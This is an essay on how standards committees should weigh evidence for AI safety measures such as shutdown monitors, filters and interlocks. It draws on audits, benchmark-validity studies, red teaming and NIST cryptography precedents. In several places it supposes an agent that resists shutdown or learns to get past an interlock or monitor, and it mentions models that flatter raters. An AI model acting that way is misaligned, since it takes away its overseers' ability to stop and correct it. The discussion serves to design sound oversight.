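The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues in Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (2026) that developers increasingly write the standards they are judged by. A company must document that it complies with laws such as the AI Act even though most of the standards are missing. When a case reaches a court or regulator, the company's document may be the only detailed account of what compliance means, so it starts to define the law.

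Cofone gives the example of a government agency that uses AI to look for fraud. No standard sets an acceptable rate of false accusations, so the agency or its supplier chooses one. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm in this way and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Cofone thinks a published limit on errors could have forced a correction before so many families suffered. The limit would have helped only if somebody had measured the errors and had the power to stop the programme.

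Cofone's useful test for any AI rule is whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. The clause about acceptable safety fails this test. The clause that sets a limit of one blackout per 1,000 years passes only in part. The developer can't change the limit, but still chooses the simulation, the test commands and the argument that connects them to the limit.

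He proposes that lawyers and engineers draft rules together and that research funders support concepts both groups can use. He admits that these steps wouldn't close the gap by themselves, and that companies that write their own rules risk having a court later reject those rules.

The frontier safety frameworks show how loosely companies can write such rules. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Companies could have avoided much of this weakness, because one that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent.

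Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This is a serious problem for standards that set results, because the companies closest to the systems had mostly not said what result they were aiming for. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

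Several of the companies measured risk relative to their competitors. Suppose five companies release models in turn, each slightly riskier than the last. Every company can truthfully say that its model added little risk, even though the total risk rises with each release. Yoo's comparison with the real world has the same weakness if the real world already contains a rival's dangerous model. A committee could avoid this by fixing the baseline at a particular date or setting an absolute limit.

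Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and they acknowledge that their scoring involved judgement. Some companies have also revised their frameworks since. But the wording has legal effects, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The EU's Code of Practice also requires a framework, and OpenAI published a single governance framework in May 2026 to cover its duties under both laws. A company that promises less gives regulators less to enforce, unless the law or a standard sets a minimum.

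### Independent assessors and published criteria

Supporters of result-based standards can reply that developers shouldn't judge their own safety cases, and that independent assessors would judge them against published criteria.

The most detailed plan is in *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026). They want auditors to check developers' safety claims with secure access to staff and private information, including the model's internals, training records and governance documents. Auditors would look at the whole company, because a model can cause harm before its release and a good test result is little evidence that managers would act on a bad one. Auditors would also choose their own measures and criteria instead of accepting the company's.

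Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest, which they recommend as a minimum for frontier AI, matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, which would give auditors more private information and a broader view of the company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, so for some time auditors would have to take important claims partly on trust.

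An audit's conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them changed. If the developer of our grid agent gave it a new model, the earlier result of 4 dangerous commands in the simulated year would no longer be good evidence, and the auditor would have to reassess the agent. This is more demanding than a certificate that lasts for years regardless of updates.

Independence is harder to secure, because the company under audit usually pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and use standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want an accreditation programme and a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, whose standards would need government approval. They model this oversight on the board that Congress created in 2002 to oversee accounting firms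 after the Enron scandal. Several of these researchers work for organisations that test AI models or insure AI companies and could gain from more auditing, although people who know how to do the work are hard to find elsewhere.

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that ISO/IEC 42006 sets competence rules for auditors of AI management systems, but an auditor who meets them still may not be able to tell whether an agent could learn to get past an interlock.

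Insurers could give companies a reason to accept audits. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, want insurers to consider which standards an auditor has checked a customer against, and perhaps to refuse cover to companies that don't meet certain ones. They also call for accredited auditors. Some of them also helped write the auditing plan, so the two proposals don't independently support each other. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* calls on governments to enforce AI standards, as national regulators enforce international rules on bank capital.

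But Trout and colleagues want prescriptive standards for agents, like those of Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the dangers of electricity. An insurer with thousands of customers can't easily read hundreds of pages about each one, but it can quickly check whether an agent has a particular safeguard. If the formal standard doesn't list techniques, an insurer's checklist probably will, and its writers will need evidence that those techniques work.

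A committee could still let developers choose their own safeguards and standardise the evidence they must provide. For the grid agent, it could require an outside team that knows the interlock's full design to search for commands the interlock misses. This would address the weakness in the evidence from the 30,000 random tests, and the same requirement would apply to a developer who used a different safeguard.

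OpenAI has asked for something similar. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the company later proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before they exceed agreed capability limits, but did not specify the exact limits or how a developer would pass the check. A committee filling in those details would have to decide how far a simulation, an attack by outsiders or a mathematical argument can show that a system is safe.

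## What each kind of evidence can show about a safety measure

Someone who wants a committee to add a safety measure to a standard, such as a shutdown monitor or an output filter, may submit a mathematical proof, a benchmark score, a report from outside experts who tried to break the measure, records from companies that already use it, or a survey of expert opinion. Each kind of evidence shows something different, so more of one kind often can't make up for the lack of another.

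### Proof

A proof shows that a claim holds in every case its premises cover, including cases nobody has tried. Engineers can prove some facts about neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI. For example, a very small network could use readings a and b from two sensors on a power line to produce a score, and the safety system would disconnect the line if the score were above zero. The network would calculate 2a − b and a + b − 0.6, replace any negative result with zero, and subtract the second result from the first to get the score.

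During a fault, a is between 0.4 and 0.6, and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. The first result is then at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the second is at most 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.3. The score is therefore at least 0.2, and the system always disconnects the line. This calculation covers every possible pair of readings in these ranges, which testing could not do.

The calculation is also too cautious. It combines the lowest value of the first result with the highest value of the second, but these occur at different readings, so the true lowest score is higher, at 0.4. In a network with many layers, such underestimates can build up until the method fails to prove something that is true.

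The International Standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) already explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that neural networks are robust. A committee can standardise a way of producing such proofs without deciding that any particular network is safe.

The proof about the power line applies to the network and readings as the engineer described them, and the real equipment may differ. If a corroded sensor always reports 0.1 for a, and b is 0.3, the score is zero and the line stays connected. The proof is still correct, but its premise about the readings is false. Holtman's proof about his shutdown design has the same limitation, because it assumes that nothing in the agent's surroundings makes the agent give up its reward function.

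AI may soon give committees many more proofs to read. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), language models are well suited to proposing the long, detailed steps that used to make proofs laborious. Engineers don't have to trust the model, because a separate program rejects any incorrect proof. But that program can't catch a mistake in the specification, the formal statement of what the engineer wants to prove, so a committee should spend most of its time on the specification and its premises.

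Writing the statement to be proved can be the hardest part. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that it may be unclear what correctness means for a neural network. With ordinary software, an engineer can often specify a simple property, such as that the program eventually finishes. Nobody has a formula for "this answer would help someone make a nerve agent", so nobody can prove that an output filter blocks all such answers.

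Language models also accept far too many inputs to check one by one. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10^47 different ten-token texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only try inputs and look at the outputs may have to try every input in the worst case. Verification becomes practical when the inputs have a fixed structure, such as a form with a few permitted entries.

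A verifier that examines the network's internal calculations can avoid trying every input, as in the power line example, but it must be able to handle the size of the network. The lecture notes call scalability essential because networks can have millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them), and the largest language models have hundreds of billions.

Committees can follow what verification tools can do through an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered tools, which the organisers ran on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The organisers used common file formats and hardware of equal cost, so the results are comparable. Before requiring proofs about the networks its standard covers, a committee could check whether the benchmarks include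 similar ones.

Facts about the software around an agent are often easier to prove than facts about the language model itself. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes monitors that check an agent's actions against formal rules and need only milliseconds per rule. For example, a rule could forbid the agent from sending switching commands after a stop message, and an engineer could enforce it without understanding how the model chooses its commands. But the survey lists translating ordinary instructions into formal rules and scaling up the methods as open problems.

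A proof about a simplified model of a system is enough by itself for an informative note. A proof could support a requirement if it covers a small component exactly as built and tests confirm its premises. The rule about switching commands is a plausible candidate for a requirement, but Holtman's correction to an agent's rewards is not yet.

### What benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring them. A score shows how well a system did on those tasks under the test conditions. A committee usually wants to know something broader, such as whether the system is safe to sell.

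For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They examined construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what the benchmark is meant to measure. About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but almost half of the definitions were contested, including definitions of "harmlessness". Only 53.4 per cent presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

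Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 27 per cent took at least some tasks from whatever material was readily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam written for students without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on it and still struggle with larger numbers. A filter test that copied its dangerous requests from an old public list could similarly mislead a committee.

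The exact percentages are less certain than they look, because two experts who reviewed the same 46 articles agreed only moderately. Their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the general weakness is clear enough, since almost half of the benchmarks had no evidence of validity even by the articles' own claims.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity more directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning usually did. But among benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content or measuring bias, many pairs produced rankings with almost no relation to each other, and some were negatively correlated. If a committee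 put one of these benchmarks in an annex, a model could fail it but rate highly on another benchmark for the same concept.

The scoring format was a better predictor of how similar two rankings were than the shared concept was. Some benchmarks also seem to measure the wrong thing. For one question in BBQ, a common test of bias, a model reads only that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may reason badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning benchmarks than with their results on other bias benchmarks.

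A concept such as bias may have several parts that vary separately, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. The committee would still have to decide which part it meant. Desai and colleagues also found that models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones, which is another reason to limit a filter's false alarms as well as its misses.

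### Broken tests in SWE-bench

Even a well-known benchmark that experts have checked can contain serious errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. For each problem, a model changes the code and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each problem.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4 per cent. In one case, the tests required a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentioned, so a model could fix the fault correctly and still fail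 because it chose another name.

OpenAI picked problems that its model found difficult, so the 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole set. But 82 problems were flawed, which is at least 16 per cent of the 500. A model that failed all 82 could score no more than 83.6 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent. Much of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in problems that were extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly.

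The audit also found that all the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for some of the problems, so their scores partly reflected memory. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

In July it retracted that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the replacement's 731 public tasks were broken. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the problem reviewers chose most often was overly lenient tests, which let an incomplete fix pass. In a safety standard, an overly lenient test would usually be worse than an overly strict one, because a filter could pass while still letting harmful answers through.

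OpenAI could benefit from showing that tests underrate its models, but here it was correcting a benchmark it had helped create and another it had recommended. Safety benchmarks are unlikely to be in better condition generally, since it is easier to judge whether a program works than whether an answer is harmful.

A test method therefore also needs evidence before it enters a standard. Before a committee puts a set of dangerous requests in an annex, it could have outside experts check a sample of the requests and the scoring. It could also ask several laboratories to test the same filters and compare their results, then see whether the filters that did best in the test also did best on new requests. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe how laboratories could compare results even though an AI model may give different answers to the same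 question. The laboratories would agree in advance how much the measured result may vary, and would report the variation between runs and between machines.

With this evidence, a benchmark could support recommending the measure. The committee could also require developers to run the test and publish the result. It should be more reluctant to require a particular score, since developers will then train and choose their systems to reach it.

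### What a run of successes proves

A developer may report that its filter blocked every dangerous answer in a test. How much this proves depends on the number of trials. If the filter's true miss rate is p, its chance of blocking n independent answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. For a miss rate of 1 per cent and 300 trials, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A filter with a higher miss rate would be even less likely to block them all.

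If a measure has no failures in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the rate is at most 1 per cent, and 30,000 support 1 in 10,000, which is what the developer of our grid agent claimed for its interlock. A claim of 1 in 100 million would take 300 million trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the 1 per cent claim would then take about 470 trials.

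The calculation applies only if the trials resemble real use and are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. If the 300 requests are really 30 requests, each written in ten ways, and the filter either blocks all ten versions or misses them all, the developer has only 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10 per cent.

An adversary breaks the assumption completely. In the grid example, an agent that had learned the interlock's weaknesses would do so. Attackers learn from each failed attempt, reuse what works and may share it with others. A long run of successes in random trials is therefore good evidence only about ordinary users. Defences that did well in their developers' own tests have repeatedly failed when other researchers tested them harder.

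### Attacks by independent experts

In an adversarial test, often called red teaming, testers try to defeat a measure. One success proves that the measure can fail. If nobody succeeds, the committee knows only that these testers failed with the time, skill and access they had.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the research on how developers manage the risks of their most capable models. It reports that red teaming depends on the testers' skill, is often not rigorous, and regularly misses failures before deployment. A recent public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. This is strong evidence that the models' defences could fail, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of attempts.

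Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open question how developers should use a test that found little or nothing. A committee could at least require testers to report how hard they tried, because "outside experts found no way past the monitor" might describe two people who spent an afternoon with a public demonstration or ten people who spent a month with the complete design.

A safe with Underwriters Laboratories' TL-15 rating has resisted expert attack with common tools for 15 minutes of working time, and a TL-30 safe has resisted for 30. An AI standard could similarly state the size of the attacking team, its access and the number of hours it worked. But someone who finds a way past an AI monitor can often use it on every copy, whereas a burglar has to break into each safe separately.

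Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require adversarial tests by people organisationally independent of the developers, with reports that lead to corrections. They also want standards to require collections of simulated threats, updated regularly as new kinds of attack appear. They recognise a conflict, because a test for a standard should give similar results in different laboratories, but good attackers keep changing their methods. One solution is to standardise the effort, access and reporting, and let the testers choose the attacks.

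Assessors also have to know when such a test is necessary. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches the Act's duties with ways to check compliance. It distinguishes controls, such as governance and documentation, from tests of how a system behaves. It classes red teaming as a test, but manual override, which lets an operator take over the system at any time, as a control. Checking that a stop button exists and that staff know how to use it may be enough for a simple system. If an agent might resist shutdown, somebody should test the button while the agent has a reason to prevent shutdown.

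A committee can reasonably require developers to submit their safeguards to adversarial tests even when it doesn't yet trust any particular safeguard. If one independent team makes a serious attempt to break a safeguard and fails, that could justify recommending it. Before requiring the safeguard, the committee should want several teams to have tried and failed to break it, at least one of them with full knowledge of the design, and a plan to repeat the tests as attackers improve.

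### Experience in use

Records from real use cover conditions that are hard to recreate in a laboratory, such as tired operators and unusual equipment. They can also reveal harm that builds up slowly. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations, spread over many separate chats, in which ChatGPT had given him harmful advice. Tests of single short exchanges could miss such a pattern.

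Experience is most informative about failures that are common and easy to notice. Operators of a shutdown monitor will find out within days if it raises too many false alarms, but they may need decades to learn how well it prevents blackouts. Suppose 200 grids use the monitor for five years, or 1,000 grid-years, without a blackout. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as one blackout per grid in about 330 years, three times the limit of one in 1,000 years in the earlier example.

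The grids may also have been safe for some other reason. Perhaps no agent tried to resist shutdown in those five years, so the monitor had nothing to catch. A committee could learn more by comparing similar grids with and without the monitor, or by asking for records of near misses, where the monitor raised an alarm and an operator confirmed that something was wrong.

Incident data leave out whatever people don't notice or don't report. A company usually won't learn that its filter let through instructions for a weapon unless the user does something with them. If users and staff report only one failure in ten, five reports represent about 50 failures. If the number of reports doubles the next year, the filter may have gotten worse, or people may have gotten better at noticing its mistakes. A standards committee also needs to know how often people used the system, which an incident database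 may not include.

Ziosi and colleagues describe several of these gaps in AI incident reporting. There is no shared definition of a reportable incident, and databases use incompatible fields, which makes patterns hard to find. Reports concentrate on well-publicised misuse and under-represent failures on the developer's side. Only a small fraction of reported incidents lead to a visible response. Ziosi and colleagues also describe reporting outside the EU as largely voluntary, although California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026.

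Ordinary experience can support a requirement where failures are frequent, visible and well reported. A committee shouldn't rely on experience alone when a requirement is meant to prevent a rare disaster, however many years a company has gone without one. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that when nobody knows the right threshold for a new system, standards should require developers to release it in stages, with more users at each stage and monitoring for early signs of trouble. This would provide experience with the system while fewer people are at risk.

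### Expert judgement

Experts can judge a measure before anyone has test results, and they can weigh evidence that doesn't fit into one number. But a survey of experts shows only what those surveyed believed at the time.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed experts about 27 measures, and 76 of the 303 invited responded. They rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, serious threats to public safety such as chemical or biological weapons, and harmful discrimination. Eight measures stood out, partly because the experts often included them among the ten they thought would work best together.

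| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would work, from the lowest to the highest of the four risks |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Outside audits of models before deployment | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% |
| Governance focused on risk, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% |
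| Input and output filtering | 51–84% |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | 51–78% |

Of the eight measures, only filtering acts directly on what a system does. The others concern how companies assess, govern and report risks. The survey therefore supports standards on results and processes more strongly than it supports requiring any particular technique.

These percentages don't show how effective a measure is. All 76 experts could agree that a filter reduces a risk even if each of them thought the reduction was small. Uuk and colleagues also asked the experts to assume that the law required every measure, that companies implemented it properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. Those assumptions were sensible for comparing the measures in principle, but a committee particularly needs to know whether developers can implement a measure properly. At least 91 per cent of the experts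 considered each measure technically feasible, which is encouraging, but a feasible filter could still fail against a determined attacker.

The sample probably affected the answers. About 80 per cent of the respondents worked at universities or non-profits, and only 7.9 per cent worked in industry, where people know most about the practical difficulties. Uuk and Brouwer work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger rules on AI. The experts were also judging measures for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which came out long before today's agents.

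More recent expert work gives a less confident picture. The 2026 security agenda by Gekker and colleagues also drew on expert opinion, but it did not repeat the survey. The February 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues lists unsolved problems instead of collecting votes. Its 29 co-authors include Holtman, Casper, Gipiškis and Eder, who put their names to the same list even though their proposals for admitting measures differ considerably. The co-authors may not all endorse every statement in the review.

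Expert judgement alone could support an informative note, or a recommendation for a cheap measure that is unlikely to do harm. Every other kind of evidence also requires expert judgement, because somebody has to decide whether a proof's premises are realistic or whether the attackers tried hard enough. A committee should record who made these judgements and what evidence they had seen, so that later members can tell when to reconsider the judgements.

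### Unsettled questions about current safeguards

Safety engineers usually try to remove a danger from the design first, add guards if they can't, and rely on warnings and instructions last. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises standards writers on safety, uses this order because a guard can fail and people may ignore instructions. Ziosi and colleagues try to arrange AI safeguards in a similar order, and find that the safeguards closest to the design don't clearly work better than the others.

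Filtering dangerous material out of the training data resembles a safer design. Early evidence suggests that it can reliably keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model, but it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Developers also make mistakes when they sort huge collections of text in many languages. The same passage may also be harmful in one context and useful in another.

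After this first stage of training, developers can use people's ratings to teach a model how to behave. The raters make mistakes and disagree, and a model that learns to please them may flatter users instead of telling them the truth. Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge through "unlearning". Ziosi and colleagues report that current methods suppress this knowledge in most situations, but a determined user can bring it back. A benchmark of ordinary requests could therefore greatly overstate what unlearning achieves. Ziosi and colleagues also report that researchers have no consensus on how durable such measures are.

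Safeguards around the model can fall short in different ways. A monitor detects danger but prevents harm only if a person or another system responds in time. It may also become less accurate as models and users change. Filters and other guardrails may allow harmful behaviour or block legitimate use. Developers can try to steer a model by changing its internal calculations while it runs, but Ziosi and colleagues find that these methods are still brittle and have not provided meaningful assurance of safety.

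A committee could use this list to decide what evidence to ask for. For unlearning, it would want the results of attacks by people trying to recover the knowledge. For a monitor, it would want results from the models and users the monitor will face, and evidence that operators act on the alarms. It has less reason to ask for another survey on whether either measure is a good idea.

The table below gives the strongest status that each kind of evidence could usually support by itself. A committee can assign a stronger status when one kind fills the gaps in another, for example when a proof covers the interlock and outside experts have attacked the rest of the system.

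| Kind of evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Strongest status by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A property holds in every case the premises cover | Whether the premises fit the real system, and whether the property is the right one | Information, or a requirement for a small component if tests confirm the premises |
| Benchmark test | How a system performs on a fixed set of tasks | Whether the tasks measure the right thing, and what happens under attack | Recommendation, if the test method has its own evidence |
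| Adversarial test by independent experts | That a measure can fail, or that it withstood a known amount of effort | What more skilled or better-informed attackers could do | Recommendation after one serious test, or a requirement after several |
| Experience in use | How a measure works with real users and equipment | Rare, unnoticed and unreported failures | Requirement, where failures are frequent, visible and well reported |
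| Expert judgement | What a particular group believed at a particular time | Whether the group was right, and how large the effect is | Information, or a recommendation if the measure is cheap and unlikely to do harm |

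## The cost of waiting against the cost of admitting a measure that fails

A standard can admit a measure that later proves ineffective or harmful (mistaken admission), or exclude one that would have reduced risk (mistaken exclusion). A committee voting on a shutdown monitor risks the first error if it votes yes and the second if it votes no, and the two errors harm different people.

If a standard admits a monitor that does nothing, developers are harmed first, because they have to buy and run it. Operators may be harmed more later if they trusted the monitor and gave their agents more freedom because of it. Excluding a monitor that works mostly harms the public, such as households that lose power in a blackout it would have prevented. They will probably never learn that a committee considered the monitor and left it out.

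Drug regulators face the same imbalance. Patients injured by an approved drug can sue, but deaths from delayed approval usually appear only in estimates. Many members of a standards committee work for companies that would have to pay for the monitor, and few represent the households. This probably makes committees too ready to exclude measures, although companies that sell monitors push for admission.

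### A three-year example

Suppose a monitor has a 50 per cent chance of working. If it works, it averts 10 units of harm a year, and if it doesn't, it causes 5 units of harm a year through wasted money and misplaced trust. A one-year test would settle whether it works. The committee cares about the next three years.

| Decision | Total if the monitor works | Total if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
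| Admit it permanently now | 30 | −15 | 7.5 |
| Wait for the test, then admit it if it passes | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Admit it provisionally, and withdraw it if it fails the test | 30 | −5 | 12.5 |

Provisional admission is the best option because the public gets a year of protection while the test runs, and developers waste only one year's spending if the monitor fails.

But this assumes that the committee always withdraws a failed monitor. Let q be the probability that it doesn't, perhaps because too many companies have installed the monitor. Developers then pay 5 units in each of the two remaining years, or 10 in all. The monitor fails the test half the time, so the average falls by 0.5 × 10 × q, to 12.5 − 5q. Waiting yields 10, so it is better when q is above 0.5.

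The result is sensitive to several facts that a committee could try to find out:

- **The chance that the monitor works.** If it is below one in three, provisional admission loses on average in its first year, and waiting is better even if withdrawal is certain.
- **The harm a failed measure does.** If a failed measure cost 20 a year instead of 5, waiting would be better by 5 units, again with certain withdrawal. Holtman's correction to an agent's rewards could be such a measure.
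- **The length of the test.** If the test took two years, waiting would yield only 5, while provisional admission would yield at least 7.5 however bad the committee was at withdrawing things.
- **The life of the standard.** Over ten years instead of three, a failed monitor that nobody withdraws wastes nine more years of money. Waiting then becomes the better choice once q is above about 0.11.

Somebody also has to run the test. If no laboratory does, the committee gains nothing by waiting, and even admitting the measure permanently would have been better. A committee that says it is waiting for evidence should therefore be able to name who is producing it.

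Nobody seems to have measured q for AI standards, because so few exist. NIST has set cryptographic standards for decades, and two of its cases show what waiting can prevent and how hard withdrawal can be.

### SIKE, broken before admission

A large quantum computer could break the methods that most of the internet uses to agree on secret keys. In December 2016, NIST invited cryptographers to submit replacements, which anyone could then try to break. Submissions closed in November 2017, and NIST narrowed the list of candidates in January 2019, July 2020 and July 2022.

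One of the survivors was SIKE. Each user has a secret map between two elliptic curves, which are mathematical objects common in cryptography. The user publishes the curve the map leads to and where the map sends certain points. SIKE was secure only if nobody could work out the map from this information.

On 5 July 2022, NIST selected its first algorithms for standardisation and kept SIKE and three others for further study, according to its *Third Round Status Report*. On 30 July, Castryck and Decru (2022) showed in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* how to use the extra points to recover the secret map. Their program broke SIKE's smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Sutherland (2022) reported in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that breaking the strongest version took about 20 hours, and that the attack took less than five minutes to solve a challenge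 for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

In a later talk, Castryck and Decru (2023) dated the design behind SIKE to 2011, so it had survived 11 years of public study, more than four of them in the competition. A committee that treated a long record without a successful attack as proof of security would have admitted it.

Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025) report in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* that SIKE's designers then acknowledged it was insecure, and that attempts to repair it were ineffective or had weaknesses of their own. NIST dropped SIKE. It published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, seven years and eight months after the invitation.

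In March 2025 NIST chose HQC as a second general-purpose method for agreeing on encryption keys. HQC relies on a different mathematical problem from the first method, so that one breakthrough would not defeat both. Its closest rival, BIKE, sent less data. But HQC and BIKE both occasionally fail to decrypt a legitimate message, and attackers can learn from these failures. Estimates of HQC's failure rate had stayed stable, while researchers were still finding in the final round that BIKE's failure rate was too high. NIST preferred HQC because its analysis was more mature, even though later work suggested that small changes could fix BIKE.

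NIST was clearly right to wait on SIKE. If it had standardised SIKE in 2017, companies might have relied on it for five years, and withdrawing it wouldn't have restored the secrecy of messages that eavesdroppers had already recorded. Waiting also carried a risk, because eavesdroppers could store messages protected by the old methods and decrypt them once they had a quantum computer, but those methods still worked against existing computers.

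An AI committee could copy much of this. It could publish several candidate monitors, give outsiders a few months or years to attack them, pay for successful attacks and choose monitors that rely on different signals. In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE in real connections alongside an established method, so that an attacker would have to break both. A committee could likewise recommend an unproven monitor only in addition to an ordinary stop button, which would reduce the harm if the monitor failed.

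The comparison is weaker in other ways. SIKE hardly changed while people attacked it, but an AI monitor has to work on agents that improve every few months. Everyone could also agree that SIKE had failed, because the attackers' program recovered the secret key. If a monitor misses 12 of 100 staged attempts by an agent to prevent its shutdown, experts may argue about whether the attempts were realistic. And while cryptographers could keep using the old methods, operators of a new kind of agent may have no established protection to fall back on.

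### Dual_EC_DRBG, admitted despite doubts

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, so computers need good random number generators. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, contributed a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG to a standard that NIST published in 2006. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology examined how the generator came to be included.

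The generator uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s that changes at every step. It multiplies Q by s to produce its output, and P by s to produce the next secret number. If the person who chose the points knows a number e for which P = eQ, they can multiply the output by e to get e × sQ = sP, which reveals the next secret number and lets them compute every later output. The generator cuts 16 bits off each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

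Researchers pointed out this possible trapdoor in 2005. In 2006, others showed that the output had a slight statistical bias, which should have disqualified the generator anyway. Dropping more bits from the output would have removed the bias and made the trapdoor impractical to use. NIST instead added a way for users to generate their own points, but it still recommended the NSA's points, and a product had to include them to pass NIST's validation programme.

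In 2007, the security writer Bruce Schneier warned in *Wired* about the trapdoor. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard. Within days, NIST (2013) strongly recommended that people stop using the algorithm. NIST (2014) removed it from a draft the following April and published the final revision in June 2015 (*NIST revises key computer security publication on random number generation*).

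NIST advised against the generator eight years after the first warning, and took nearly two more years to finish removing it. By then, more than 50 validated products contained it, though many of them used another generator by default.

John Kelsey of NIST, who worked on the standard, explained why it included the generator in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015). NIST had relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked. The drafting group ignored or played down outside criticism, the generator had a champion in the group, and members wanted existing products to comply with the standard. NIST's staff also told the visiting committee that they had asked whether they thought there was a trapdoor. They should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one.

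An AI committee could easily make the same mistake. It could ask whether its members think a monitor has a hidden weakness, find no evidence of one, and admit the monitor even though only its seller fully understands it. Frontier developers know more about their agents than most committee members do, and they have an interest in the outcome, much as the NSA did. Once companies have installed a monitor, the committee will also hear that withdrawing it would be unfair to them. These pressures are good reasons to expect q to be high.

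Dual_EC is weaker evidence against early admission itself. The same standard offered three other generators, so the public gained almost nothing from including Dual_EC, and NIST had a simple way to make it safe. A committee that has no other way to detect an agent resisting shutdown has much more to gain from an unproven monitor. It may also find the monitor harder to withdraw, because NIST told users to switch to one of the other three generators, while the committee would have no alternative to recommend.

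Kelsey doubted that NIST's new procedures, such as publicly answering every comment, would be enough to stop another Dual_EC, and he put more faith in independent expertise and a change of culture. It would also help if doubtful measures expired unless the committee renewed them.

### How evidence ages

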